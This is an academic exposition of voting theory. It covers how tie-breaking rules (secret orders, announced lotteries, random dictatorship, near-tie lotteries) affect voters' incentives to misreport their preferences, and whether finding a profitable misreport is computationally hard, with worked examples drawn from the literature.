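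Brandt, Bullinger and Lederer (2021), in *On the Indecisiveness of Kelly-Strategyproof Social Choice Functions*, show that four reporters are enough for this conclusion. They also prove three results about what Kelly-strategyproof rules must do when reporters may be indifferent:

- Some rules, including plurality and all other scoring rules, consider only which positions each option occupies in the rankings. With at least four options and three reporters, every Kelly-strategyproof rule of this kind sometimes returns an option x even though another option is at least as good as x for everyone and better for someone.
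- Other rules consider only how many reporters prefer x to y, for each pair. With three or more options, if such a rule is Kelly-strategyproof and never returns an option of the kind just described, its choice set always includes at least one favourite of every reporter.
- Suppose that every option can win alone for some list of reports. With at least three options and four reporters, a Kelly-strategyproof rule must sometimes return an option that every other option beats.

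None of these results holds for strict rankings. The omninomination rule is a counterexample to the first result, and the uncovered set, which is related to the minimal covering set, is a counterexample to the second. The top cycle is a counterexample to the third, because an option that loses to all the others can't belong to the smallest set whose members beat every option outside it.

The drawback is especially clear in the second result. If each reporter has a single favourite and no two reporters share the same one, the choice set contains all of those favourites, even if the group as a whole strongly prefers one of them.

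The results are worse still for a secret order. When reporters can be indifferent, the Pareto rule remains Kelly-strategyproof but is no longer Fishburn-strategyproof. Suppose two reporters are both indifferent between b and c, but the first ranks a first and the second ranks a last. The Pareto rule returns all three. If the first reporter claims to prefer b to c, b Pareto-dominates c, so the rule returns only {a, b}. If the secret order is c, a, b, the first reporter now gets a instead of c. Under every other order, she does as well as before.

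Brandt, Saile and Stricker (2018) prove in *Voting with Ties* that, with at least three options and three reporters who may be indifferent between options, no Fishburn-strategyproof rule both treats all reporters alike and always excludes *Pareto-dominated* options. An option is Pareto-dominated if another is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. The researchers found the proof by translating the conditions into logical formulas for a solver, and verified it with a separate proof checker. Even the smallest case allows about 3.3 × 10^384 rules that treat reporters alike, too many to check one by one. The proof uses 21 lists of reports, and the researchers showed that no proof of this type could use fewer than 19.

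If the rule must also treat the options alike, two reporters and a much shorter proof are enough:

1. One reporter ranks the options a, b, c and the other ranks them b, a, c. By symmetry, a and b must tie, and c is out because both prefer b to it.
2. The second reporter is now indifferent between b and c and ranks both above a. Option c is still out. If a won alone, the second reporter would gain by reporting b, a, c to bring back the tie. If b won alone, the second reporter in step 1 would gain by claiming to be indifferent between b and c and to rank a last. So a and b must tie again.
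3. The first reporter is now indifferent too, with a first and b and c level. Since b and c are in identical positions, the choice set contains both or neither. If it contains both, the first reporter gains by claiming to prefer b to c, which produces {a, b}. If it contains neither, a wins alone, and the first reporter in step 2 would gain by claiming to be indifferent between b and c.

In every case, somebody has a safe misreport. Under the theorem, the one practical way to avoid this is to restrict what reporters can express. If each person's preferences only divide the options into good and bad, *approval voting*, which elects the options that the most people call good, meets all the conditions.

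### Optimists and pessimists

Even with strict rankings, Fishburn-strategyproofness does not deter everyone. In the top-cycle election, reporter 5 has no safe misreport, but if she would be nearly as happy with a as with d and could not bear c, she might still put a first. Duggan and Schwartz prove that with three or more options, no rule for strict rankings can meet all four of these conditions:

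- *Citizens' sovereignty*: every option is in the choice set for at least one list of reports.
- *Nondictatorship*: there is no reporter whose favourite always wins alone.
- *Residual resoluteness*: there is no tie if all reporters submit the same ranking, or if all but one do and the remaining person differs only by swapping the top two options.
- *Nonmanipulability*: no misreport ever passes the test described below.

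The test uses a reporter's beliefs about how ties will break, where a belief gives every tied option a probability above zero of winning. It pairs a belief about the tie after her true report with a belief about the tie after her misreport. The misreport passes if, for every such pair, some utility function that fits her ranking gives the misreport the higher expected utility.

Reporter 5's misreport passes. Suppose she thinks c has a 10% chance of winning the three-way tie. If d is worth 1 to her, a is worth 0.95 and c is worth 0, honesty is worth at most 0.9 on average and the misreport is worth 0.95. If she thinks c's chance is only 1%, the misreport is still better if a is worth 0.995. However small c's chance is, the misreport is better if a is worth almost as much to her as d.

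Earlier theorems about ties assumed that all reporters agree on the probabilities. Duggan and Schwartz consider this plausible for a lottery but often not for other tie-breakers. In their example, the House of Representatives decided the 1824 US presidential election, and the result surprised some voters more than others. Their theorem lets each reporter have her own beliefs.

Equivalently, a misreport passes the test exactly when an optimist or a pessimist with the same ranking would gain from it. Ianovski (2016), in *Two statements of the Duggan-Schwartz theorem*, shows why for an early version of the theorem. If the misreport adds an option better than anything in the honest tie, the reporter might value that option so highly that even a small chance of it outweighs everything else. If it removes an option worse than anything in the new tie, she might dislike that option so much that avoiding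 even a small chance of it outweighs everything else. But if neither the best nor the worst possible result improves, a reporter who gives each of those two results a 50% chance has nothing to gain, whatever her utilities.

Duggan and Schwartz prove the theorem by reducing it to Arrow's impossibility theorem, which concerns rules for combining individual rankings into a group ranking. They define the group as preferring x to y if x wins alone when everyone moves x and y to the top of their rankings without changing which of the two is higher. If a rule met all four conditions, these group preferences would have a combination of properties already proved impossible.

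Residual resoluteness excludes rules such as omninomination, which returns a tie whenever one person names a different favourite from everyone else. Yet omninomination deters both optimists and pessimists from misreporting. An honest reporter's favourite is always in the choice set, so an optimist can't improve on it. A misreport can remove only that favourite, so a pessimist can't get rid of anything she dislikes. The Pareto rule also deters both types and violates residual resoluteness. Truthful rules are therefore still possible under the theorem, but they leave much of the decision to the tie-breaker.

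### Why the order of "for every" and "some" matters

In the Duggan-Schwartz test, the utility function may depend on the beliefs. Reporter 5 needed to value a at more than 0.9 under one belief and more than 0.99 under another. If the test instead required a single utility function for which the misreport benefits her under every belief, her misreport would fail the test, because however highly she values a, honesty is better if she is confident enough that d will win the tie.

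Duggan and Schwartz point out that with this stricter test, their theorem is false. Their counterexample is the Condorcet rule with three reporters and three options. It returns either one option or all three, so there are three kinds of change to consider:

- A misreport might turn a three-way tie into a win for x. This pays under every belief only if x is the reporter's favourite. But she already ranks her favourite first and can't give it any more support.
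- A misreport might turn a win for x into a three-way tie. This pays under every belief only if x is her least favourite. But she already ranks it last.
- A misreport might turn a win for x into a win for y, which she prefers. But her true ranking already supports y against x, and x beats y anyway.

The stricter test is equivalent to the Kelly comparison. A misreport can benefit the reporter under every belief only if the worst option in the new choice set is at least as good as the best one in the old set. This condition depends only on the reporter's ranking, so a misreport that passes the test for one utility function passes it for all utility functions with the same ranking. Brandt's theorem therefore extends the counterexample to any larger number of reporters or options.

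This explains how the top cycle can be strategyproof by Brandt and Lederer's standard and manipulable by Duggan and Schwartz's. Brandt and Lederer count a misreport as manipulation only if everyone with a given ranking should welcome it, while Duggan and Schwartz require only that, for each set of beliefs, there could be someone with that ranking who would welcome it. Under a secret order, the top cycle stops people who misreport only when it is safe, but not those who feel strongly enough to gamble.

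The test would be too weak to be useful if a misreport only had to benefit the reporter under some pair of beliefs. A misreport could then pass without changing the choice set, because the reporter could believe that the same tie would break differently after a lie.

The table summarizes the results for strict rankings and at least three reporters. A "no" means the rule fails for some numbers of reporters and options.

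| Rule | Kelly-strategyproof | Fishburn-strategyproof | Deters optimists and pessimists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omninomination, Pareto | yes | yes | yes |
| Top cycle, Condorcet rule | yes | yes | no |
| Minimal covering set, bipartisan set | yes | no | no |
| Plurality, Borda, Copeland | no | no | no |

Some of the remaining misreports may do little harm. Reporter 5's misreport only narrows the choice set, so the winner is still an option that honest reports would have included. Duggan and Schwartz suggest studying a condition that allows such misreports and forbids all others, but they leave open whether a similar impossibility would follow.

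### Uncertainty about the rule escapes the theorem

The Duggan-Schwartz theorem applies to one known rule with an unknown tie-breaker. Holliday and Pacuit show by computer search that an optimist or a pessimist may have no sure misreport when reporters are also unsure which of several rules will apply. With three options and six reporters, the Condorcet rule and Copeland's rule each give both types a sure misreport, but neither type has one when reporters don't know which of the two rules will be used. Pairing the Condorcet rule with Baldwin's rule, the maximin rule or either version of Nanson's rule also leaves both types without a sure misreport.

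Comparing the Condorcet rule with Copeland's rule shows how this happens. Copeland's rule scores each option by the number of options it beats minus the number that beat it. An optimist can gain under the Condorcet rule only by turning a sole win for another option, x, into a three-way tie that includes her favourite, a. Her true ranking must put x second, because she couldn't lower it if it were last. She then reports x below the third option, z. With six reporters, x beat z by at least four to two, so x now at worst draws with z, and it still beats a. Under Copeland's rule x therefore scores at least 1 and a at most 0, so a stays out of the choice set and she doesn't gain as she did under the Condorcet rule.

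A pessimist can gain under the Condorcet rule only by ranking her second choice above her favourite to turn a three-way tie into a sole win for her second choice. This works only if her second choice already draws with her favourite and beats her last choice. In that case, Copeland's rule already excludes her last choice from the choice set, so the same misreport doesn't help her.

This reasoning requires an even number of reporters. With five, one person can reverse a three-to-two result, which can create a cycle that leaves all three options tied under both rules. The protection also covers only sure misreports. The optimist's move adds her favourite to the choice set under the Condorcet rule and leaves x as her best possible result under Copeland's, so it is a safe misreport by her own standard.

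## What an announced lottery among tied options changes

When a uniform lottery for breaking ties is announced, a reporter knows that every tied option has the same chance of winning. If she also knows how the others have reported, she can work out what each of her possible reports is worth to her on average.

### What a misreport is worth

In the three-reporter plurality election, reporter 3 prefers c to b and b to a. Let c be worth 1 to her, a worth 0 and b worth t, somewhere in between. If she is truthful, all three options tie and her average is (1 + t)/3. If she names b, it wins outright and she gets t. Lying pays when

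t > (1 + t)/3, which simplifies to t > 1/2.

So she should lie if b is closer in value to c than to a.

In the five-reporter election, the fifth reporter prefers d to a and a to c. If she reports truthfully, a and c tie, but if she names a, a wins for certain. The average of her utilities for a and c is lower than her utility for a, so lying gives her a higher expected utility under every utility function that fits her ranking. Here the lottery, like a secret order, is a worse defence than a public alphabetical order.

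More generally, a reporter gains from adding an option to a tie if she values it above the average of the currently tied options, and from removing one if she values it below that average. The table applies this to elections from the previous sections. It identifies each option by its place in the misreporter's true ranking. As before, t is the value of her second choice when her favourite is worth 1 and her third choice 0.

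| Election | After the truth | After the misreport | When lying pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, three reporters | first, second, third | second | t above 1/2 |
| Plurality, five reporters | second, third | second | always |
| Negative plurality, two reporters | first, second, third | first, second | always |
| Borda, five reporters | second | first, second, third | t below 1/2 |
| Top cycle, five reporters | first, second, third | second | t above 1/2 |

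Even the Pareto rule fails under an announced lottery, although with strict rankings it leaves no safe misreport under a secret order and deters both optimists and pessimists. *Manipulation and the Pareto Rule* (Feldman, 1979) gives an example with two people and four options. The first person ranks them a, b, c, d and the second ranks them d, c, a, b. Both prefer a to b, so the rule drops b and returns {a, c, d}. If the first person instead submits b, a, d, c, the rule keeps b because it is her stated favourite, and drops c because both rankings place d above it. Her true second choice replaces her true third in the three-way tie, which raises her average utility whatever her exact utilities are.

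If the order is secret, the same lie would help her in 8 of the 24 possible orders and hurt her in 4, so a cautious person would not risk it. Someone who considered all the orders equally likely would lie in either case. Announcing a uniform lottery gives everyone a reason to consider them equally likely.

### Why a draw at ties is not enough

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, treats the draw as part of the voting rule. The combined procedure, which he calls a decision scheme, turns every list of rankings into a probability for each option. It is strategyproof if no reporter can ever raise her expected utility by misreporting, whatever the others report and whatever utilities fit her true ranking. Gibbard shows that a scheme is strategyproof exactly when it meets two conditions:

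- If a reporter rearranges the options at the top of her ranking without moving any of them below the rest, the total probability that one of them wins stays the same. She may rearrange the lower options too.
- If she moves an option up, its probability never falls.

Plurality with a tie lottery violates the first condition. In the five-reporter election, the fifth reporter's top two options are d and a. When she swaps them, the probability that one of them wins rises from 1/2 to 1. In the three-reporter election, swapping c and b raises the probability that one of those two wins from 2/3 to 1. A reporter who values her top two options almost equally and dislikes the third gains from either swap. Gibbard uses utilities of this kind to prove that the condition is necessary. If a misreport makes some top group of options more likely to win, a person who values everything in the group at about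 1 and everything else at about 0 gains from it.

Gibbard considered the hope that a group could choose the best options in some reasonable way, draw lots only if several remained, and so remove the incentive to lie. His main theorem rules this out. Every strategyproof scheme amounts to a lottery over simpler schemes, and each of those either depends on one person's ranking alone or can elect only two of the options. He gives three examples, all of which he calls unattractive:

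1. Draw one ballot at random and elect its first choice.
2. Collect the ballots, draw two options at random, and hold a majority vote between them using the ballots.
3. Toss a coin to decide which of these two procedures to use.

In the majority vote between two drawn options, a false ranking can change the result only by reversing the voter's true order of that pair, and any such change gives her the option she likes less.

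Barberà (1977), in *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance*, proved that if a mechanism limits the role of chance and satisfies a unanimity condition, either people can manipulate it or it has a dictator. To avoid both, a mechanism that satisfies this condition must therefore use chance for much more than settling the occasional tie.

### Drawing a ballot instead of an option

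The first of Gibbard's examples is *random dictatorship*, in which the organizers draw one ballot at random and choose the option at the top of it. Nobody has a reason to lie, because a reporter's ballot matters only if the organizers draw it, and in that case she does best to have her favourite at the top.

Gibbard credits the economist Hugo Sonnenschein with a corollary that singles out this method. Suppose there are at least three options, and an option cannot win if everyone ranks the same other option above it. Then the only strategyproof schemes are lotteries over dictators, in which each reporter has a fixed probability of deciding alone. Schemes confined to two options fail the requirement because everyone might prefer a third option to both.

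Random dictatorship looks reasonable beside some of the alternatives. In the earlier election with 99 first places for a and one for b, drawing a ballot elects b 1% of the time, while the omninomination rule elects b half the time. But the voter who put b first might be the only person who can tolerate b, and Núñez and Pivato reject random dictatorship because it lets a single voter impose an outcome that everyone else considers the worst.

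It also never selects a compromise that is nobody's favourite. Suppose one person values a at 1 and c at 0, another values c at 1 and a at 0, and both value b at 0.9. Drawing a ballot is worth 0.5 to each of them. Both would rather have b, which cannot win. Gibbard generalizes this example in a second corollary. With three or more options, if a strategyproof scheme never produces a lottery that everyone likes less than some other available lottery, it has a single fixed dictator.

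These theorems assume strict rankings. Gibbard describes another truthful scheme for cases where people may rank options as equal. A fixed dictator gets one of her favourites. If she has several, a second person chooses among them, and a predetermined list settles any remaining ties. But he notes that allowing ties does not help much, because every strategyproof scheme must still behave like one of his lotteries whenever nobody is indifferent.

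### What survives a uniform lottery

Drawing a ballot at random gives more popular options a better chance. If two of three reporters name option a, it wins with probability 2/3. A uniform tie lottery gives every member of the choice set the same chance, however many reporters name it, so even fewer rules are truthful.

Feldman (1980), in *Strongly nonmanipulable multi-valued collective choice rules*, identified the rules under which no misreport can raise the reporter's expected utility from the uniform lottery, whatever utilities fit their ranking. If reporters submit strict rankings and every option can win alone for some list of reports, only dictatorships and *duumvirates* qualify. A duumvirate returns the favourites of two fixed people and draws between them if they differ.

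The result follows quickly from Gibbard's. Feldman had already shown that a rule of this kind never returns an option that everyone ranks below another, so with three or more options it must be a lottery over dictators. Take a reporter whose probability p of being the dictator is above 0 and below 1. If she ranks x first and everyone else ranks y first, x wins with probability p. But a uniform lottery between x and y gives each of them 1/2, so p must be 1/2. The same holds for every reporter whose probability is between 0 and 1, and the probabilities sum to 1, so there are exactly two such reporters.

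Adding a third person to a duumvirate can give someone a reason to misreport. Suppose a rule returns the favourites named by three people, and two of them favour a while the third favours c. One of the two who favour a ranks the options a, b, c and values them at 1, t and 0. If she reports honestly, a and c tie, which is worth 1/2 to her. Since someone else is already naming a, she can name b and still keep a in the tie. The three-way tie is worth (1 + t)/3 to her, which is more than 1/2 if t is above 1/2. In a duumvirate she cannot gain this way, because a wins outright if both people name it, and if the other person does not name a, her naming b removes a from the draw.

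In *Strategy-proof Social Choice Correspondences*, Barberà, Dutta and Sen (2001) let people rank choice sets instead of only the options, which gives the rule more information. They again require that every option can win alone, and they add that an option must win alone if it is everyone's favourite (unanimity). If everyone values a set at the plain average of its members' values, the only strategyproof rules that meet these requirements are again dictatorship and the rule that combines two fixed people's favourites.

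Barberà and colleagues also consider reporters who use unequal weights for the options' chances of winning a tie-break, as in the model of Karmokar and colleagues. Each person may have her own weights. This allows more kinds of preferences, so a rule must deter more possible lies, and only dictatorship deters them all.

Two dictators no longer prevent misreporting when the tie-breaking order is secret. Suppose the second person's favourite is c, and the first person values a, b and c at 1, 0.9 and 0. She suspects that whoever breaks ties is biased against a, so she gives the options weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 and expects tied options to win in proportion to their weights. Reporting honestly gives her a tie between a and c, worth 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. Naming b gives her a tie between b and c, worth 0.54/0.9, or 0.6. Under an announced uniform lottery, the two ties would be worth 0.5 and 0.45,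 so she would stay honest. The lottery therefore has an advantage over a secret order, but it protects only a rule that ignores everyone except two people. These results also assume equal chances, whereas the theorem of Duggan and Schwartz allows reporters to disagree about how ties will break.

### Random checks in large groups

Since full strategyproofness costs so much, some researchers settle for slightly less. Núñez and Pivato (2019), in *Truth-revealing voting rules for large populations*, keep an ordinary rule, such as Borda's with any tie-breaker, and add a small probability q of a random check:

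1. With probability 1 − q, the organizers elect the winner under the ordinary rule.
2. With probability q, they draw one reporter and two options at random, and elect whichever of the two she ranked higher.

Núñez and Pivato compare this to random tax audits. The check, like Holliday and Pacuit's special rules, works because any false strict ranking reverses at least one pair of options. If the check used only the reporter's first choice, she could rearrange the rest of her ranking without risk.

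With three options, the calculation is short. Let N be the number of reporters and let g be the smallest difference in value between any two options for a particular reporter, on a scale where her favourite is worth 1 and her least favourite 0. A check selects her with probability 1/N and any given pair with probability 1/3, so a lie costs her at least qg/(3N) on average. It can help her only if a single report could change the winner under the ordinary rule. If she puts the probability of that at τ, she gains at most (1 − q)τ. She should therefore be truthful if

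qg/(3N) ≥ (1 − q)τ.

Suppose there are a million reporters, q is 1%, and she thinks a single report has a one in 10 billion chance of mattering. The condition then holds if her options are at least 0.03 apart in value. Núñez and Pivato show that if τ falls faster than 1/N as the group grows, the organizers can reduce q towards zero and still make truthful reporting the best choice for almost everyone. The drawback is that the check may elect the wrong option, with probability at most q.

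This guarantee depends on reporters being confident that the result will not be close. A reporter is confident enough if she expects one option to lead by a fixed share of the vote, give or take ordinary random variation. She is not if she expects an even race between people voting independently, because her estimate of τ then falls only in proportion to 1/√N. Even a reporter who considers every margin in either direction equally likely puts τ at about 1/N. If her options are 0.1 apart, the condition above then requires q to be at least 97%.

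Núñez and Pivato concede that their result does not cover the *impartial culture*, a standard model in which every voter is equally likely to submit any ranking, but they consider that model unrealistic. Their argument is plausible for a national election with a clear favourite. It is of little help to a committee, or to any group that adopted a tie-breaking procedure because it expected ties.

The idea also works for approval voting, with a different check. The organizers draw a reporter and an option. The option wins if she approved it. Otherwise, they draw a replacement at random from all the options. She therefore does best to approve exactly the options she values above average.

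### Spreading the chance over near-ties

Birrell and Pass (2011), in *Approximately Strategy-Proof Voting*, tolerate small gains from lying and make no assumptions about what reporters believe. They call a rule ε-strategyproof if no misreport raises anyone's expected utility by more than ε, with utility measured from 0 to 1. They argue that people may not bother with a small gain, because lying is unpleasant and working out a profitable lie takes effort.

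An ordinary tie lottery allows large gains because a single report can change the probabilities abruptly. In the five-reporter election, one misreport raises a's chance from 1/2 to 1. Birrell and Pass make the change gradual by extending the lottery to options that come close to winning:

1. For each option, count the fewest reports that would have to change for the ordinary rule to elect it. Call this number d. For the actual winner, d is 0.
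2. Give the option a weight of 1 − ξd, or zero if that is negative. With k options, ξ = ε/(k(k + 1 + ε)).
3. Draw the winner with probabilities proportional to the weights.

Changing one report changes each d by at most one and therefore each weight by at most ξ. Birrell and Pass show that each option's probability then moves by at most ε/k, which limits any gain from misreporting to ε.

Birrell and Pass's main example has 100 million voters, three options and an ε of 0.001. An option then has no chance of winning if more than about 12,000 reports would have to change to elect it. Birrell and Pass use 12,500 as a round figure and consider errors of this size comparable to the miscounts in a real election. Under plurality, each changed report can close the gap between two options by two votes, so the leader needs a lead of about 24,000 to be certain of winning.

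Within that range, the rule often elects the wrong option. Suppose the runner-up trails by about 12,000 votes, which 6,000 changed reports would close, and the third option is far behind. The runner-up has half the leader's weight, so it wins one time in three.

In small groups, a small ε makes the outcome too random. Suppose 100 reporters choose among three options by plurality, all of them name a, and ε is 0.005. About 50 reports would have to change to elect either of the other options, so each of those options has a weight of about 0.98, and the unanimous favourite wins only 34% of the time. To guarantee that it wins, the organizers would have to raise ε to about 0.26. They would then have to accept that some misreports might gain a reporter about a quarter of the difference between her best and worst outcomes.

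Birrell and Pass also offer a version in which the weights shrink exponentially. With ε at 0.005, an option's weight halves for every 278 additional changed reports it needs to win, while in the linear version the first halving takes about 1,200. Close runners-up therefore win less often than in the linear version, but even the least popular option keeps some chance. With 100 million voters and three options, the probability of electing an option that needs more than 5,000 changed reports to win is at most 0.00001.

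Birrell and Pass prove that if a rule limits the gain from lying to a few hundredths, it must quite often elect an option other than the ordinary winner in some situations, unless the ordinary rule is a dictatorship or can elect only two options. Suppose a design always gives the ordinary winner at least a 70% chance. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, there is some situation in which a reporter can lie to change the ordinary winner from b to an option a that she prefers. She might value a and everything she ranks above it at 1, and everything below a at 0. Her expected value is then at most 0.3 if she is honest and at least 0.7 if she lies, so she gains at least 0.4 by lying.

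Núñez and Pivato's rule elects the ordinary winner with probability at least 1 − q in every situation, so misreporting must still offer large gains in some situations. The rule works only if reporters consider those situations too unlikely to plan for.

Birrell and Pass also state that when ε is below 1/(nk³), where n is the number of reporters, only lotteries over one-person and two-option schemes can be ε-strategyproof. This is a little too strong. If the organizers used plurality with probability ε and otherwise followed a randomly drawn ballot, the rule would not be such a lottery, yet nobody could gain more than ε by lying. In practice, though, this rule would be close to random dictatorship, so it offers no way to make an ordinary rule almost truthful.

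### How bad the result can be when everyone is strategic

The results so far concern one person's incentive to lie. In *Impact of Tie-Breaking on the Manipulability of Elections*, Bailey and Tovey (2024) study how much the final result can differ from the honest one when all reporters act strategically. They compare a publicly known tie-breaking order with a lottery that gives each tied option an equal chance.

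Bailey and Tovey study *Nash equilibria*, in which no reporter can get a better outcome by changing only her own report. Some of these are absurd. For example, if there are at least three reporters and they all name an option that everybody hates, none of them alone can prevent it from winning. Bailey and Tovey exclude such cases by assuming that reporters are *minimally dishonest*, meaning that a reporter departs from the truth only as far as she must to get a strictly better outcome.

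They measure the damage by the *price of anarchy*, the largest possible ratio of the honest winner's score to the equilibrium winner's score, with both scores calculated from honest reports. If the equilibrium winner comes from a draw, they average its honest score over the draw. A value of 1 means that strategic reporting does no harm by this measure.

Under plurality, the ratio can be infinite with either tie-breaker, because an option that is nobody's favourite can win. In a small version of Bailey and Tovey's construction, three reporters rank the options a, b, c and two rank them c, a, b. Honest reports elect a by three votes to two. But if the first three all name b, then b wins, even though it is nobody's favourite. When the known order puts b last in any tie, none of the three gains by switching back to a, because b and c would then tie on two votes and c, their worst option, would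 win. They would also keep naming b under a tie lottery, since a chance of c winning is worse for them than a certain win for b.

To compare the tie-breakers despite the infinite ratios, Bailey and Tovey rescale each option's score to lie between 1 and m, the number of options. With a known order, the rescaled price of anarchy is (2m + 1)/3, because the honest winner can lose in an equilibrium only if at most about two-thirds of the reporters rank it first. With a tie lottery, it is m, the highest value the scale allows. For three options, the figures are 7/3 and 3.

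An election with four reporters shows how the lottery removes the remaining protection. All four like a best. Two rank the options a, b, c and name b, and the other two rank them a, c, b and name c. Options b and c tie, and the organizers draw one at random. If someone who named b named a instead, c would win outright with two votes, which is the worst result for her. Likewise, if someone who named c named a instead, b would win, which is the worst result for that person. So the group elects b or c, although everyone would rather have a.

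This equilibrium can't exist under a known order. If b ranks above c, b wins the tie, and it would still win if one of the reporters naming c switched to a, her true first choice. She gains nothing by lying, so she switches. Hiding the order would bring the equilibrium back, because each reporter would again prefer some chance of her second choice to the certainty of her last.

Bailey and Tovey find the opposite for *majority judgment*, under which reporters grade every option and the option with the highest median grade wins. With u grades and m options, the price of anarchy on the original scale is u − 1 under a known tie-breaking order. Under a tie lottery, it is the larger of (um − m)/(u + m − 2) and (u − 1)/2. With six grades and four options, the lottery lowers it from 5 to 2.5. The paper's abstract reverses the whole comparison and says the lottery helps plurality, but the results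 given here match its theorems and conclusion.

Two elections with three reporters, four options and grades from 1 to 6 show where the improvement comes from. In the first, the known order puts a at the top. The true grades are:

| Reporter | a | b, c and d |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 each |
| 2 | 1 | 1 each |
| 3 | 6 | 5 each |

The honest medians are 1 for a and 5 for b, c and d. If reporter 3 gives b, c and d a grade of 1 instead of 5, their medians fall to 1, all four options tie, and a wins because of the order. With honest grades, an option with a median of 5 would have won.

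In the second election, the organizers use a tie lottery, and the true grades are:

| Reporter | a | b, c and d |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 each |
| 2 | 6 | 1 each |
| 3 | 5 | 6 each |

Now a is the honest winner with a median of 5, and the others have a median of 1. Reporter 3 can again force a four-way tie, this time by grading a at 1. But a stays in the draw and wins a quarter of the time, so the winner's honest median averages 2, and the ratio is 2.5. The benefit shrinks as the number of options grows, because a then shares the draw with more poor ones. With 40 options and six grades, the price of anarchy under the lottery is about 4.5, not far below the 5 under a known order.

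## Whether an uncertain tie-breaker makes a false report hard to compute

To gain from misreporting, a reporter must find a false report that helps her, and ten options can be ranked in more than 3.6 million ways. In 1989 Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proposed using this difficulty as a defence. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026), which applies the idea to AI leaderboards, summarizes their argument that manipulation is a real threat only if people can easily compute the action that gets them what they want. *Elections in the Post-Quantum Era* (2024) calls this kind of protection a complexity shield.

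An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input, such as its square or cube. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also give one for every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most computer scientists believe none exists. In this section, the reporter knows all the other reports. A rule is "easy" for her if a polynomial-time algorithm finds the report she wants, and "hard" if finding it is NP-hard.

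### The greedy algorithm

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick found that for many rules a reporter can build her ranking one place at a time instead of searching through the possible rankings. As Conitzer and Walsh describe the method, she picks an option she would like to elect and ranks it first. She then fills the other places from the top down, each with any remaining option that can go there without overtaking her chosen one. If no remaining option fits a place, her chosen option cannot win.

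Suppose that four reporters rank four options under Borda's rule as follows:

- reporter 1 ranks them b, a, c, d
- reporter 2 ranks them b, c, a, d
- reporter 3 ranks them a, b, d, c
- reporter 4 ranks them c, d, a, b.

This gives a 7 points, b 8, c 6 and d 3. A fifth reporter truly ranks them a, b, c, d. If she is honest, a and b tie on 10. To make a win alone, she proceeds as follows:

1. She ranks a first, which brings it to 10 points.
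2. Second place is worth two points. Option b would reach 10 and draw level with a, so it doesn't fit. Option c would reach only 8, so she puts it second.
3. Third place is worth one point. Option b would reach 9, which is low enough.
4. Option d goes last and stays on 3.

The report a, c, b, d elects a by 10 points to 9. This removes the tie, so it no longer matters how the organizers would have broken it.

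The method finds a successful report whenever one exists. Suppose she gets stuck even though some report would elect a. Among the options she has not yet placed, one stands highest in that report. Only options she has already placed can stand above it there, so the report gives it at least as many points as it would get in the place she is trying to fill. Even with those points it finishes below a, and a scores at least as well at the top of the ranking she is building. The option would therefore fit in that place, which contradicts her being stuck. With ten options, she needs at most 45 of these checks for each option she might try to elect.

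Now suppose that reporter 4 swaps her last two options and submits c, d, b, a. Option a then has 6 points from the others and b has 9. The fifth reporter can raise a to 9, but b has 9 even if she ranks it last, so she can at best make a tie with b. Obraztsova, Elkind and Hazon, in *Ties Matter* (2011), adapt the greedy algorithm to any known tie-breaking order. No option may score more than a, and only options below a in the order may tie with it. If the order favours a, the algorithm returns a, c, d, b. If it favours b, the algorithm shows that a cannot win.

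If the order is secret, she doesn't know which of the two answers applies, but she can still find the same report. If she reports honestly, b wins by 11 points to 9, so forcing a tie between a and b can't leave her worse off and may get a elected. Secrecy affects only a reporter who cannot avoid the tie, and in this election it makes the result of her false report uncertain but the report no harder to compute.

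The greedy algorithm works if each option's score depends only on which options each reporter places above and below it, and never falls when a reporter moves it up. All scoring rules meet these conditions, as do Copeland's rule and *maximin*, which scores each option by its support in its worst majority comparison. Hare's rule does not, because the effect of a ranking depends on the order in which options drop out. Bartholdi and Orlin proved in 1991 that a successful false report under Hare's rule is hard to compute even for a single reporter.

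### Lists of possible rules

In *Manipulation Under Voting Rule Uncertainty* (2012), Elkind and Erdélyi consider a reporter who knows only that the voting rule is on a certain list. She wants her favourite to win alone whichever rule applies. Elkind and Erdélyi mention an unknown tie-breaker as one case their model covers.

They prove that the greedy algorithm extends to any finite list of rules that meet the conditions above. At each place in her report, the reporter uses an option only if it stays below her favourite under every rule on the list. As far as they know, the algorithm handles every classic rule that is easy for one reporter, so organizers cannot make a false report hard to compute by hiding which of several such rules applies.

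When the tie-breaking order is secret, a voter doesn't need a list of the possible orders, because her favourite is guaranteed to win under all of them only if it wins without a tie.

Elkind and Erdélyi show that uncertainty about which of two rules is in use can make a false report hard to compute even when it is easy under each rule alone, but they had to invent the rules. Both follow Hare's rule with one exception. Under the first, a reporter gets her first choice elected if she ranks three designated options at the bottom in a particular order. Under the second, she must rank them in the reverse order. If she knows which rule is in use, she can use its exception, unless somebody else has already used it for another option. If she doesn't know, she can't use both exceptions with one ballot, so under at least one of the rules her first choice has to win by Hare's rule itself.

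A list of possible voting rules is usually hard to manipulate if it contains both a rule that is easy to manipulate and one that is hard. Elkind and Erdélyi prove this for Hare's rule paired with either Borda's rule or plurality. But an organizer willing to use Hare's rule could get the same computational protection by announcing it.

Their reporter has an all-or-nothing goal. They suggest, but do not study, the case of a reporter who wants a safe misreport, which would better describe the fifth reporter in the second Borda election.

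### Ties settled by a uniform lottery

Under an announced lottery, a reporter who cannot avoid a tie may want to choose which options are in it. In their 2011 paper, Obraztsova and colleagues give her a value for each option and ask how she can find the report with the highest average. They prove that this is easy for every scoring rule. In the second Borda election, their algorithm works as follows:

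1. She finds the lowest winning score she can bring about, by giving the most points to the options that have the fewest. The ranking d, a, c, b gives b the win with 9 points, and no report can make the winning score lower.
2. She checks which options she could elect alone with more than 9 points. Only b qualifies.
3. She looks for the best tie at exactly 9 points. Starting with b alone, she goes through the other options from her favourite down, and adds each one that she values above the average of the current tie and can bring to exactly 9. Option a needs three points, so she swaps it with d. Option c is worth less to her than the average of a and b, so she stops.

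The resulting report, a, d, c, b, produces a tie between a and b.

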